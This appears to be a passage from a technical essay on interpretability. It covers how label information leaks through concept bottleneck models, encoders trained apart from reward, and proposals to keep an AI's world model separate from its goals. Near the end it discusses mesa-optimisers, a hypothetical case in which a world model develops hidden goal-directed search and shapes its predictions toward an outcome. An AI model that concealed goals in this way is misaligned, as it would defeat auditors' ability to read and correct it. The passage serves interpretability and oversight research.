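The true concept carries 0 bits of information about the label. The soft output carries 1 bit, because it takes four values and each one identifies the label. Thresholding leaves only the concept, so the information about the label falls back to 0 bits. The model predicts stripes correctly every time, and a person reading "0.90" would have little reason to suspect that the difference from 0.95 mattered.

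Simple checks could miss the leak. The average output is 0.5 for both labels, so the output is uncorrelated with the label, and a linear probe trained to predict the label from the output alone would do no better than chance. But a label predictor with a hidden layer could separate the extreme values from the middle ones and get every label right.

Joint training would encourage this coding. With cross-entropy, the loss on a concept is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A model that always output 0.95 for striped animals and 0.05 for the others would have a concept loss of 0.051 per picture. The leaky model's concept loss averages 0.078, which is 0.027 higher, but its label loss is lower by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 because the predictor no longer has to guess. The leak therefore lowers the joint loss unless λ is above about 26, and a smaller gap between the two values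 would add even less to the concept loss. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds.

The leak also makes interventions unreliable. A user who replaces 0.90 with 1 erases the digit that encoded the label. The predictor would then treat every striped animal as an extreme case, output A, and be right half the time.

### What joint training puts into a concept

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in the knee x-rays by training models with a single concept unit, for each of the ten concepts in turn, using the same λ as Koh and colleagues. They compared these models with a *concept oracle*, a label predictor that receives the true value of the concept. A model that uses only that concept to predict the label should do about as well as the oracle. The root mean square errors below are averaged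 over five training runs and cover two of the single concepts and the full set.

| Concepts in the model | Joint | Sequential | Independent | Oracle (true concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 6 only | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Concept 10 only | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| All ten | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

The joint model with only concept 10 did nearly as well as the model with all ten, although the true value of concept 10 predicts the grade poorly. A single unit could hold most of the information the network could extract from the x-ray, because the unit outputs a real number while the concept has only a few levels. The joint model beat the oracle by a wide margin on all ten concepts, which is strong evidence of leakage.

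With all ten concepts, the joint and sequential models had the same error, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them. The oracle's error of 0.16 indicates that the ten concepts nearly determine the grade, so the two models' error comes mostly from predicting the concepts incorrectly from the image.

Margeloiu and colleagues described the sequential and independent models as close to the oracle, and concluded that independent training may be the only regime that works as intended. Their results leave some doubt about sequential training. The sequential model had a lower error than the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, and tied on the other. The standard deviation between training runs was below 0.01. A predictor given only an estimate of the concept would not usually beat one given its true value, so some extra information seems to have leaked even though g had never trained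 on the grade.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used an attribution method, which estimates how much each input contributes to an output, to trace which concepts mattered to each bird model's predictions. The sequential model's pattern explained 47 per cent of the variation in the oracle's pattern, and the joint model's explained only 24 per cent. When they applied attribution methods to the image pixels, they found that the "wing pattern" unit depended on the whole bird under both independent and joint training. Training a unit without gradients from the task label therefore did not make it depend on the right part of the picture, although they warn that existing attribution methods may be unsuitable for testing this.

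### Leakage without sight of the task

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur under sequential training. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the correct answer for both concepts was always no and the concepts were useless for the task. They trained the concept model on those answers, froze it, and trained a second network to predict odd or even from its two outputs. The second network reached 69 per cent accuracy, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, as there were equal numbers of odd and even digits.

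The concept model had learned to answer no every time, but its scores still varied from image to image because a classifier's score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between yes and no. The scores for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the main direction in which the images vary, and a predictor given only that position could tell odd from even 86 per cent of the time. The concept model needed no information about the task to pass on this position through its scores.

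Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, reduced the mechanism to four clusters of points on a plane, centred at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Only points in the two upper clusters have the concept. The label alternates from one cluster to the next, so the concept carries no information about it. A concept model only has to learn the boundary between the upper and lower pairs, but its score rises roughly with height and so still distinguishes the four clusters, much as in the stripes example. A predictor that labels each point by its three nearest neighbours reached 85.6 per cent accuracy from the soft concept and 49.5 per cent from the hard one.

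Lockhart and colleagues also ran a version of the digit test without 3s and 4s, and got 67.3 per cent from soft concepts and 50.5 from hard ones. With all the digits included, the figures were 64.2 and 59.6. The smaller difference suggests that the original test exaggerates the gap between soft and hard concepts for cases where the concepts occur in the data.

The amount of leakage also depends on incidental design choices. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5 per cent accuracy, but the outputs of a separately trained concept model predicted it with 95.9 per cent. Passing the outputs through a sigmoid, which squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, reduced this to 89.5 per cent. Neither of the accuracies obtained from the model's outputs measures how closely the concepts relate to the label.

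Separate training therefore blocks only one of the two routes by which label information can enter a concept unit. It removes the label's gradients, which can push that information into the unit during joint training. But the unit still computes its score from an input that contains information about the label, and the concept loss does not require it to discard information beyond the concept. For concept 10 in the knee experiment, the error was 0.80 with the true concept, 0.75 with sequential training and 0.44 with joint training, so most of the reduction came only when the label's gradients could change the unit. Finding label information in a separately trained encoder is thus not evidence that the later objective influenced it.

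Independent and sequential training produce the same concept model, so any mutual information between its outputs and the label is also the same. The difference is in the label predictor, which independent training fits only on true concepts, so it never learns what a score of 0.90 rather than 0.95 might mean. A probe would find the label in the concept outputs under either regime, but only the sequential model's predictor has learned to use it.

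### Measuring how much leaks

Mutual information between a label and a set of continuous outputs is hard to compute exactly, so researchers estimate it. Parisini and colleagues and Makonnen and colleagues both published estimates of leakage in 2025. Makonnen and colleagues measure

I(Y;Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ,C),

the information that the model's outputs add about the label for someone who already has the true concepts. They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts alone and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the model's outputs. Each classifier's average cross-entropy loss estimates one of the two uncertainties, and the difference is the leakage. In the stripes example the first classifier is left with 1 bit of uncertainty and the second with none, so the estimate should come out at 1 bit.

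This conditional measure can detect leakage that comparing I(Ĉ;Y) with I(C;Y) would miss. If a poor concept model loses half a bit of the true concepts' information about the label and gains half a bit about the label from elsewhere, the two mutual informations are equal, but the conditional measure still gives half a bit of leakage.

Makonnen and colleagues tested the estimates on synthetic data in which they controlled the leakage. Some input features determined the concepts, while the rest leaked into the simulated concept outputs and also helped determine the label. The estimate should have fallen as they moved features from the leak to the concepts, and it did in nearly all settings. It was steadier with more data, less noise, and XGBoost (a method that combines many small decision trees) as the classifier. A few estimates were negative, though the true quantity cannot be. The measure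 also behaved as they expected in preliminary tests on jointly trained soft models. Since most of this work used synthetic data, small differences in estimated leakage between two real models deserve little weight.

Both formal measures also have a problem that better estimation would not fix. Lockhart and colleagues built a data set in which every point with one label lies where the two concept classes overlap, and every point with the other label lies where the concept is clear. The true concept does not help predict the label, but a concept model that outputs the correct probabilities would give about 0.5 for the first group and values near 0 or 1 for the second, which reveals the label. Both measures count this as task leakage, although these are exactly the probabilities a reader would want to see. A positive measurement therefore does not by itself show that a concept unit encodes anything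 improper.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to threshold the concept predictions into hard concepts. This brought accuracy on the digit test and the four clusters back to chance, which is the correct result. But thresholding also discards legitimate uncertainty. On Lockhart and colleagues' overlapping data, a predictor with hard concepts was right 51.9 per cent of the time, although the model's uncertainty alone would have been enough to predict nearly every label correctly.

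One proposed compromise keeps dropout on at prediction time. The concept model runs many times on the same input with different units switched off, each run makes a hard prediction, and the average of these predictions becomes the concept value. If the runs disagree, the concept is uncertain. This raised accuracy on the overlapping data to 95.2 per cent and left it at chance on the four clusters, where only leakage could have raised it. Averaging soft predictions in the same way did not prevent leakage, as accuracy on the clusters stayed at 83.7 per cent. The evidence comes from toy data and digits, so how much accuracy the method would lose on a task like bird identification remains to be measured.

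Hard values also do not guarantee that concepts are meaningful. Mahinpei and colleagues defined concepts by slicing the space of digit images at random, then trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones using hard or soft values of those concepts. With one random concept, accuracy was 55.8 per cent for hard values and 59.2 per cent for soft ones. With a hundred, it was 78.3 and 92.4 per cent. If the hard values match the true labels of these random concepts, the formal definition does not count their success as leakage, because the concepts themselves carry the information. High accuracy would still mislead a reader who took it as a sign that the concepts were the right ones.

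Another approach is to give the model somewhere else to encode the surplus information. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on data with three independent coordinates, x, y and z. The three concepts were whether each coordinate was positive, and the label was whether at least two were. They scored predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

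A network given only the true concepts for x and y reached an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained model with units for only those two concepts reached 0.999, and each unit predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a free unit that could have represented z lowered the AUC for z only to about 0.69, and the free unit did not reliably line up with z across training runs. Even in a model with a supervised unit for each of the three concepts, the units mixed the concepts somewhat, predicting those they were not meant to represent with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67.

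A side channel passes extra information from the picture to the label predictor, outside the concept units. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that this channel may carry information about the same concepts, so a user who corrects one concept can't be sure of having changed all the information the predictor receives about it. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) combined a side channel with concepts that the model predicts one after another, and Espinosa Zarlenga cites results in which such models respond well to interventions.

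Researchers have also tried to disentangle concepts with *concept whitening*, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020. It removes correlations between the dimensions of a representation and aligns some of them with concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues trained such a model to decide whether digits from 1 to 6 were less than 4. They aligned two dimensions with "is a 1" and "is a 2" and left others free to represent "is a 3", but could still predict all three concepts from any of the dimensions. Two variables can be uncorrelated and still fully dependent, as the output and the label are in the stripes example. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore recommend minimising mutual information between dimensions instead when the concepts are independent, but note that one dimension could still encode several concepts.

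Espinosa Zarlenga lists further proposals, including GlanceNets, by Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), which are designed to prevent leakage, and a method by Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) that uses decision trees to inspect and control it. Each decision in a tree is an explicit test of one number, so if a tree trained on the stripes data tested whether the "stripes" output was above 0.92, a reader would see at once that the tree was using more than the presence of stripes.

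### The case for keeping some leakage

Some of these remedies, such as hard concepts, are meant to leave the predictor with little information beyond the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this goal is wrong for most real tasks, because the concept list is incomplete. A list is *complete* if I(Y;X | C) is close to zero, so the picture adds almost nothing about the label once the true concepts are known. The knee concepts are nearly complete. But labelling concepts is expensive, and it is hard to foresee every concept a task will need. If "scales" is missing from the list, a model confined to the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. Language models can propose concepts, but models built on such lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that those lists are incomplete too.

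In that situation an accurate model has to get the missing information from somewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must divide into a part C̄ᵢ, which a user changes when intervening, and a residual Rᵢ. *Sufficiency* requires that I(Y;R | C) ≈ I(Y;X | C), so that the residuals together hold all the label information the concepts lack. *Localisation* requires that

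I(Y;C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

where the subscript −i means all the other concepts. In words, the part that the user changes should contribute as much to predicting the label as the true concept does. In the stripes example, a model could meet both conditions by storing a plain 0 or 1 for stripes in one unit and the label bit in another. Correcting the stripes unit would then leave the label bit alone.

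He proposes to encourage this with an extra term in the training loss. During training, the true concepts overwrite the predicted ones, the label predictor runs on the result, and the loss includes the penalty for any wrong label. If overwriting leaves the predictor with the true concepts C and the residual R, the lowest possible value of this penalty is

H(Y | C,R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y;R | C).

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so training can lower the penalty only by raising I(Y;R | C), which is sufficiency. The derivation assumes localisation, for which he has no comparable proof. He expects localisation to emerge because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the overwritten units directly is simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere.

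His main experiments used the bird photographs with only 22 of the concepts. Several kinds of leaky model responded well when a user supplied true concepts, while others barely improved. Adding the new loss term made those other models responsive too. It even worked on an ordinary network with no concept loss. He picked 22 units in a late layer of that network and overwrote them with true concepts during training. By the end, those units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

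The clearest comparison is between an independently trained model and a leaky one with 500 unsupervised units beside its 22 concept units. Trained with the new term, the leaky model named 73.3 per cent of the birds correctly, against 47.6 per cent for the independent model. Its concept predictions were almost as good (an AUC of 0.937 against 0.939), and it improved with interventions. These results suggest that leakage does not always ruin interventions, and that avoiding it lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points in this task.

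### Whether a reader can still follow the prediction

Critics also object that leakage makes a model harder to interpret, even if it responds well to interventions. A bottleneck is appealing because someone can read the concepts and work out why the model gave its answer. If the label predictor also uses information outside the concepts, a reader can no longer fully reconstruct the model's reasoning. Espinosa Zarlenga attributes this argument to Havasi and colleagues, Parisini and colleagues, and others.

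He replies that models without leakage share this limit whenever the concept list is incomplete, since their concepts cannot fully explain the predictions either. A partial explanation is still useful, and experts often give partial ones too. If both explanations are partial, he sees no reason to choose the less accurate model.

For each species, he also compared the five most heavily weighted inputs in the two models' final linear layers. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, although the leaky model had 522 inputs and the independent one only 22. Two independent models that started from different random numbers shared 4.45. When the leaky model was trained without the new loss term, it shared only 2.01 with the independent model. By this measure, the predictor trained with the new term uses the concepts much as a model without leakage does.

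The reply is convincing as a defence of the leaky model for everyday use, but it confuses explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model gave its answer. An incomplete concept list cannot explain why a bird belongs to its species. If a model passes only hard concepts to a linear predictor, however, a reader can still calculate its answer, including any mistakes, from the concepts and the weights, although how the concept model read those concepts from the picture remains opaque. In the leaky model, two birds with identical concept values can receive different species names, and a reader cannot tell why from the concepts.

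The comparison of weights does not resolve this, because the five largest weights could be the same in both models while hundreds of small ones together determined many predictions. Weights on different units are also comparable only if the units vary over similar ranges. Espinosa Zarlenga's results indicate that the extra units matter a great deal. After only some interventions, the leaky model was more accurate than the independent model was with all 22 true concepts, which he takes as a sign that the leaky model uses information from outside those concepts. A direct test would hold the 500 extra units at their average values and count how many predictions changed. This would also address his complaint that claims about interpretability are too vague to test.

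The better choice therefore depends on what the user needs. A birdwatcher who wants a correct name and some of the reasons is better off with the leaky model. An auditor who wants to rule out a hidden influence on the predictions also has to examine the 500 unlabelled units, which the concept labels do not help interpret.

Leaked information may include shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in training and fail elsewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga regards this worry as legitimate but says it applies to neural networks in general. Koh and colleagues ran a relevant test, in which each bird species had its own kind of background during training and a different one at test time. The ordinary network misnamed 62.7 per cent of the birds. The joint and independent models each misnamed 48.2 per cent, so in this case joint training did not make the model more dependent on the background. Those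 models had all 112 concepts, however, and probably needed other information less than a model with 22 would.

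## Reinforcement learning experiments with separately trained encoders

An agent learning to play a game or steer a robot usually has no labelled concepts to train on. Researchers can still check what its features encode, because a simulator can provide the position of every object. Most experiments with separately trained encoders aimed to make agents learn faster, but a few also measured how closely the features match the true state of the environment, or how much information about reward they carry.

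### Keeping the reward's gradients out of the encoder

Agents that learn from images usually train end-to-end, using the rewards they collect to adjust both the encoder and the policy, the part that chooses actions. In the game where touching a red triangle earns a point, maximizing reward doesn't require the encoder to keep the positions of blue squares that have no effect, although some of that information may survive from the untrained network, as irrelevant properties did in Hermann and Lampinen's classifiers. If points are rare, the encoder also gets little feedback on what to represent. Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, give both problems as reasons to train the encoder on something other than reward, since features learned from reward may be useful for only one task and are hard to acquire when rewards are sparse.

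Instead of training the encoder in advance and freezing it, engineers can train it side by side with the policy and block the policy's gradients at the point where they would enter the encoder. Stooke and colleagues tried both. Their side-by-side version repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays for a while, choosing each action from the encoder's representation of the screen, and stores the screens it has seen.
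2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, treating the encoder's output as a fixed input.
3. The encoder trains on the stored screens with an objective that uses neither rewards nor actions.

The third step uses a contrastive objective. The encoder receives a screen, shifted at random by a few pixels, and has to pick out from hundreds of screens the one that followed shortly afterwards. It can do this by representing whatever distinguishes one moment of play from another, whether or not that affects the score. The reward's gradients never reach the encoder, but the policy, which is trained on reward, still determines which screens are in the store.

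Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020) ran an earlier test of this kind in *CURL*. Their main method trained the encoder on both a contrastive objective and reward. In one experiment, they kept the reward's gradients from reaching the encoder's convolutional layers and compared the two versions on simulated robot tasks. The version without those gradients still learned near-optimal behaviour on most tasks, but did much worse at making a simulated cheetah run.

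In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, the decoupled encoder did about as well as end-to-end training, or better, in all six robot tasks, including the cheetah. But on the cheetah, the encoder needed two updates for every policy update, while one was enough elsewhere. The earlier failure may therefore have come from too little encoder training rather than a need for reward gradients, though the two studies also used different contrastive objectives. The decoupled encoder also did comparably well in 3D mazes and in five of eight Atari games, but it did worse in the other three, especially Breakout and Space Invaders.

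These scores show that an encoder can often keep the information a policy needs without training on reward, but not that its features are easier to read. Stooke and colleagues mapped where on the screen each encoder's activity was strongest, which gives some evidence of what the features track. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the best contrastive encoder and the end-to-end encoder both responded most strongly near the ball. A weaker contrastive encoder responded to the paddle, and an untrained one mostly to the bricks. In examples from other games, encoders trained on reward also responded to the displayed score, while the contrastive ones responded only to the key objects. This could be a small case of objective leakage, but the evidence comes from only a handful of screens.

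Both studies decoupled only the convolutional layers from reward training. Later layers, which compress the encoder's output before the policy chooses an action, still trained on reward. An auditor who reads those layers would see reward-trained features even though the encoder was decoupled.

Features learned without reward can still be specific to a setting. Stooke and colleagues trained one encoder on recordings from four robot tasks, froze it, and used it for four new tasks. Agents did as well as or better than with end-to-end training. The researchers then did the same with Atari games, training on seven and testing on the eighth. Most scores were lower than with encoders trained on the test game itself, but still well above those with a frozen random encoder. The contrastive objective and the recordings had shaped these features without gradients from the reward.

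### Reading a robot's position from its features

In *Decoupling Feature Extraction from Policy Learning*, Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2019) compared learned features directly with the true state. In their simulated tasks, a robot has to reach a target that appears in a random place. It earns 1 point for reaching the target, loses 1 for hitting an obstacle, and gets nothing otherwise. A good representation should contain two positions, the robot's and the target's, and Raffin and colleagues combined three training losses to get them:

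- The *reconstruction loss* measures how well a decoder can rebuild the camera image from the representation. It favours whatever takes up a lot of the image, so it can miss a small but important object and keep a large distraction.
- The *inverse-dynamics loss* measures how well a model can tell which action the robot took from the representations before and after it. This requires the robot's position, because actions move the robot, but it doesn't require the target's position, because the robot cannot move the target.
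- The *reward-prediction loss* measures how well a model can predict the reward. It favours information about the target, since whether the robot has reached it determines most of the reward.

They trained each encoder on 20,000 images from a robot that moved at random, and then trained a policy on the encoder's output. All the representations had 200 dimensions. There were two versions, which I will call mixed and split. In the mixed version, all three losses applied to all the dimensions. In the split version, the reconstruction and reward losses applied to 198 dimensions and the inverse-dynamics loss to the remaining two.

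The table gives results for a small wheeled robot moving in two dimensions. For each true coordinate, Raffin and colleagues took the largest absolute correlation with any single dimension of the representation.

| Encoder | Robot (x, y) | Target (x, y) | Mean correlation | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split losses | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.61, 0.73 | 0.83 | 237.8 |
| Trained to predict the true positions | 0.69, 0.73 | 0.60, 0.61 | 0.66 | 243.9 |
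| Mixed losses | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.22, 0.20 | 0.58 | 216.8 |
| Random, untrained | 0.59, 0.54 | 0.50, 0.42 | 0.51 | 201.5 |
| Autoencoder (reconstruction only) | 0.50, 0.54 | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.37 | 230.3 |

The mixed and split encoders had the same three losses and differed only in which dimensions each loss applied to, yet the target was much easier to read from the split encoder. It was harder to read from the mixed encoder than from the random one. Raffin and colleagues suggest that objectives can interfere with one another when they share dimensions. An auditor also knows where to look for the robot's position in the split encoder, because two dimensions are reserved for it.

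The encoders rank differently by readability than by reward. The autoencoder had the lowest correlation in the table but the third-highest reward. Random features were easier to read than the autoencoder's but led to a lower reward. One reason is that the correlation is measured one dimension at a time, so it misses information spread over several. When Raffin and colleagues varied single dimensions of the autoencoder's representation, they found one that moved both the robot and the target in the reconstructed image. A policy can separate the two positions, and a linear probe might too. Even the encoder trained on the true positions had a correlation of only 0.66, although its policy did as well as one that received those positions directly (243.7).

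An agent trained end-to-end from pixels earned a reward of 185.2 on this task, less than agents earned with any encoder in the table. The comparison includes no correlations for the end-to-end encoder, so it is stronger evidence that decoupling can help performance than that it makes features more readable. The advantage in reward also varied by task. When a robot had to navigate to a target in two dimensions, the end-to-end agent earned 231.5, the agent with the split encoder 232.1 and the agent with the mixed encoder 183.6.

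The split encoder is separate from the policy, but one of its losses trains it to predict reward. That loss may be what made the target readable. The autoencoder, which had no reward loss, tracked the target with correlations of 0.20 and 0.25, against 0.61 and 0.73 for the split encoder. The inverse-dynamics loss also affected the layers that the two parts of the split encoder share, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect. But it suggests that information about an objective can make a feature easier to find when the objective depends on that feature.

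*Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features* (Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet, 2022) describes an encoder trained without reward to split its representation into two parts, one for what the agent controls and one for what it does not. One model predicts the next value of the controllable part from the current representation and the action. Another predicts the next value of the uncontrollable part without seeing the action, which discourages the encoder from putting action-dependent information there. A contrastive loss stops the encoder from making prediction trivial by giving every image the same representation.

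These losses can still leave uncontrollable information in the controllable part if that part has more dimensions than it needs. Kooi and colleagues therefore trained another network to predict the uncontrollable part from the controllable one, and trained the encoder to make this network fail. In a test with four small mazes, two dimensions represented the agent's position and a third represented the wall layout. They then froze the encoder and trained a policy on it. This is a cleaner example of features learned without reward than the split robot encoder. However, the mazes are simple, the method only separates what the agent can affect from what it cannot, and a reader still has to work out what the dimensions mean.

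### What actors and critics keep when they are separate

Many agents have two parts that learn from reward. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* estimates the value of the current state. The learning algorithm uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The actor and critic often share an encoder. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) asked what changes when each has its own. They call these encoders decoupled, but unlike in Stooke and colleagues' decoupled training, each encoder still trains end-to-end on the objective of the actor or critic it belongs to.

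They began by defining the ideal encoder for each objective. Let φ be an encoder, f the part that uses its output, and ℓ the loss. An encoder φ* is an *optimal representation* if it meets two conditions:

1. The lowest loss that any f can reach with φ* equals the lowest loss that any f and φ can reach together: min_f ℓ(f, φ*) = min_{f,φ} ℓ(f, φ).
2. No other encoder that meets the first condition produces fewer distinct representations.

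This is close to a minimal sufficient representation, with the training loss in place of information about a label.

Their example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It sees the specifications, the parts on the line and the part up for inspection, and accepts or rejects that part. It earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point and later points count as much as immediate ones. An agent that never makes a mistake then has a value equal to the number of parts left.

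| Situation | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Three parts left, next part sound | Accept | 3 |
| Three parts left, next part defective | Reject | 3 |
| Two parts left, next part sound | Accept | 2 |
| Two parts left, next part defective | Reject | 2 |

The actor's optimal representation has only two vectors, one for "accept" and one for "reject", and does not encode how many parts are left. The critic's has one vector for each value and does not encode whether the next part is defective. A policy that received only the critic's representation could not tell defective parts from good ones, and would do best to reject everything so that the episode doesn't end early. The example shows why the mathematical link between policy and value does not guarantee that a policy network represents the value of a state.

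Garcin and colleagues then trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. After training, they estimated the mutual information between the agents' representations and several quantities. The figures below are for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and give the change relative to an agent whose actor and critic share an encoder.

| Information in the representation about | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
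|---|---|---|
| Value (the rewards that actually followed) | +37% | +41% |
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The next representation (latent dynamics) | −96% | +324% |
| The action taken between two consecutive screens | +23% | −48% |

In every row except the first, the two encoders changed in opposite directions, as the assembly-line example would suggest. The critic's encoder specialised in information about where the game was heading and which level it was in, both of which help to predict future reward. The actor's encoder specialised in information about actions and lost nearly all its information about what would come next. With separate networks, each representation fitted its own objective more closely, and neither was a neutral description of the screen.

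The actor can benefit from losing information about the level. Garcin and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much better an agent can do on its training levels than on levels in general. The bound grows with the square root of the information that the actor's representation carries about the training level. A representation that encodes value can carry such information, because some levels offer more reward than others. The agent with separate encoders also used its capacity more efficiently, outperforming an agent with a shared encoder and four times as many parameters.

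The first row of the table is harder to explain, because the actor's encoder gained 37 per cent more information about value even though separating the networks had removed the gradients that trained it to predict value. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The critic's value estimates help determine the actor's updates, so they might train the actor's encoder to extract information about value. Or they might lead the agent to play in ways that produce screens with more information about value, some of which any encoder would pick up.

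To tell these apart, they divided the value information in the representation by the value information in the screens themselves. If the encoder had become better at extracting value, this ratio should have risen, but it didn't change significantly, while the information in the screens increased. The result was similar when they gave the critic an extra objective that made its representation reflect differences in value. The actor's encoder often shifted in the same direction as the critic's, though less, and the ratio again stayed about the same. For PPO, this suggests that the changes in value information came from the data rather than from the gradients.

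An objective can therefore affect the features of a network that it never trains, by changing that network's training data. Stooke and colleagues did this deliberately in one of their maze experiments, where the contrastive encoder's loss did not include the reward. The agent rarely saw the goal object early in training, so they trained the encoder more often on screens from stretches of play with large rewards, which showed it the goal more often. With this change, the decoupled encoder went from doing slightly worse than end-to-end training to doing better.

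### Proposals to separate a world model from an agent's goals

Some AI safety researchers propose separation on a larger scale. They would keep an agent's *world model*, which represents the world and predicts what will happen, separate from the parts that hold its goals. If the world model is trained only to predict, an auditor might be able to read what the system knows without interference from its goals.

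Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, proposed an architecture of this kind in 2022. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, a world model predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module scores those results, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest cost. If such a system does something odd, an auditor can look up which outcome it predicted and what cost it assigned to that outcome, although the auditor would still have to decode the world model's representation of the outcome. A policy network trained end-to-end may have no separate prediction to look up. LeCun's design also includes a configurator, which adjusts the other modules to the current task, so even here the world model is not entirely independent of the task.

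In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis argues that reading the world model would be enough to make an advanced AI safe, even if its plans and values remained opaque. Researchers could find a concept in the world model, such as what humans value, and train the AI to pursue it. They could also keep only the world model and train a new policy on it, which would avoid any unwanted goals the old policy had formed.

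He gives two reasons to expect a world model to be easier to read than the rest of the system. The first is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that the most efficient concepts for describing the world depend mostly on the world, so different minds should arrive at similar ones. The second is that many other parts of the system need to use the world model, which they can do only if it stores its contents in a consistent format. Researchers who worked out that format could read the whole model at once. He sees no comparable reason for an AI's goals and habits to have a consistent format.

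Ruthenis concedes that the evidence for a single world model in current systems is mixed. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its text about the tower was consistent with that location. But its text about Rome left out the tower, which it should have included if the model kept its facts about Rome in one place. He thinks that either researchers have not yet found the single world model, or one forms only in more capable systems.

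His argument also implies that a world model that forms inside an agent will be shaped by the agent's task. He cites a theorem that an optimal agent's internal summary of its training data must contain everything relevant to its decisions, and gives the example of an AI that drives a car. The AI would keep information about heavy clouds, because rain affects visibility, and drop information about planes in the sky. If researchers extracted its world model, discarded the old policy along with its goals, and trained a new policy to watch for planes, the information it needed might still be missing.

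In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building *Scientist AI* instead of an agent. It has a world model that generates theories to explain observations, and a second component that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. It is designed to understand the world rather than act in it, so it has no policy whose goals could shape the world model. Its training objective and data can still affect what its features represent.

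A common objection to all these designs is that a module's label does not guarantee what it computes. Training might produce a world model that contains its own goal-directed search, which researchers call a *mesa-optimiser*. Such a search could help with prediction, since a system that can search for good chess moves can more easily predict a strong player's moves. The module would then contain a goal, and might select its predictions to bring about some result.

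Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is moderately optimistic that a world model can remain only a world model, mainly because engineers can tailor its data structure and learning algorithm narrowly to prediction, and do the same for the value function. Others have added that training is less likely to create a component for choosing actions if the system already has one. Critics reply that each module is still under pressure to develop one, because searching for good solutions helps with almost any task. Both sides rely on argument rather than experiments. Separate training at least lets an auditor reason about each module from its own objective, which is harder when a single objective has trained everything together.

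There is better evidence for a second objection, that an agent's goals can enter its world model through the data. In LeCun's architecture, the model and actor would have to stay separate throughout training, although the actor's choices would help determine what the model learned to predict. Garcin and colleagues found this kind of influence even in PPO agents whose networks shared no parameters. Raffin and colleagues and Kooi and colleagues removed the influence by collecting data at random, but this works only where random behaviour reaches everything that matters. In a large maze, an agent that moves at random may rarely see the goal.

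A frozen world model could also go unused. One suggestion in an online discussion was to train a network on the legal moves of a game, freeze it, and add new layers that learn to play well. The frozen layers would contain a readable model of the board. But the new layers might choose moves by a simpler rule that uses little of that model, so reading it would not explain the moves. An auditor would have to intervene on the board model and check whether the agent's moves changed.

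### The claim about Othello networks

That suggestion responded to a claim that a network trained to play the board game Othello well had a much worse model of the board than one trained only on legal moves. Some participants in the discussion took this as an example of how training on reward affects a world model. They argued that an agent that maximises reward needs to represent only what affects its reward. If Othello had a button that won the game on the first move, the best possible agent would learn to press it and would learn nothing about the board. Likewise, a database of chess endgames can specify perfect play without containing any concept that a person would recognise.

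The claim is about the networks in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). Each network learns to predict the next move in a game from a written list of the earlier moves, such as "A4". It receives neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Li and colleagues trained one network on games from human championships and another on random legal games. They then trained non-linear probes to recover the contents of every square from the networks' activations.

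| | Championship games | Random legal games | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games used for training | about 112,000 | 20 million | none |
| Top predicted move is illegal | 5.17% | 0.01% | 93.29% |
| Lowest probe error on the board | 9.4% | 1.7% | 25.4% |

The network trained on expert games did have a worse board model, at least as far as these probes could recover it. But both networks were trained to predict the next move in the record, and neither was trained on reward or to win, so comparing them provides little evidence about how reward affects a world model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a later study of the network trained on random games, explicitly contrasts next-move prediction with the objective of AlphaZero, which was trained to win.

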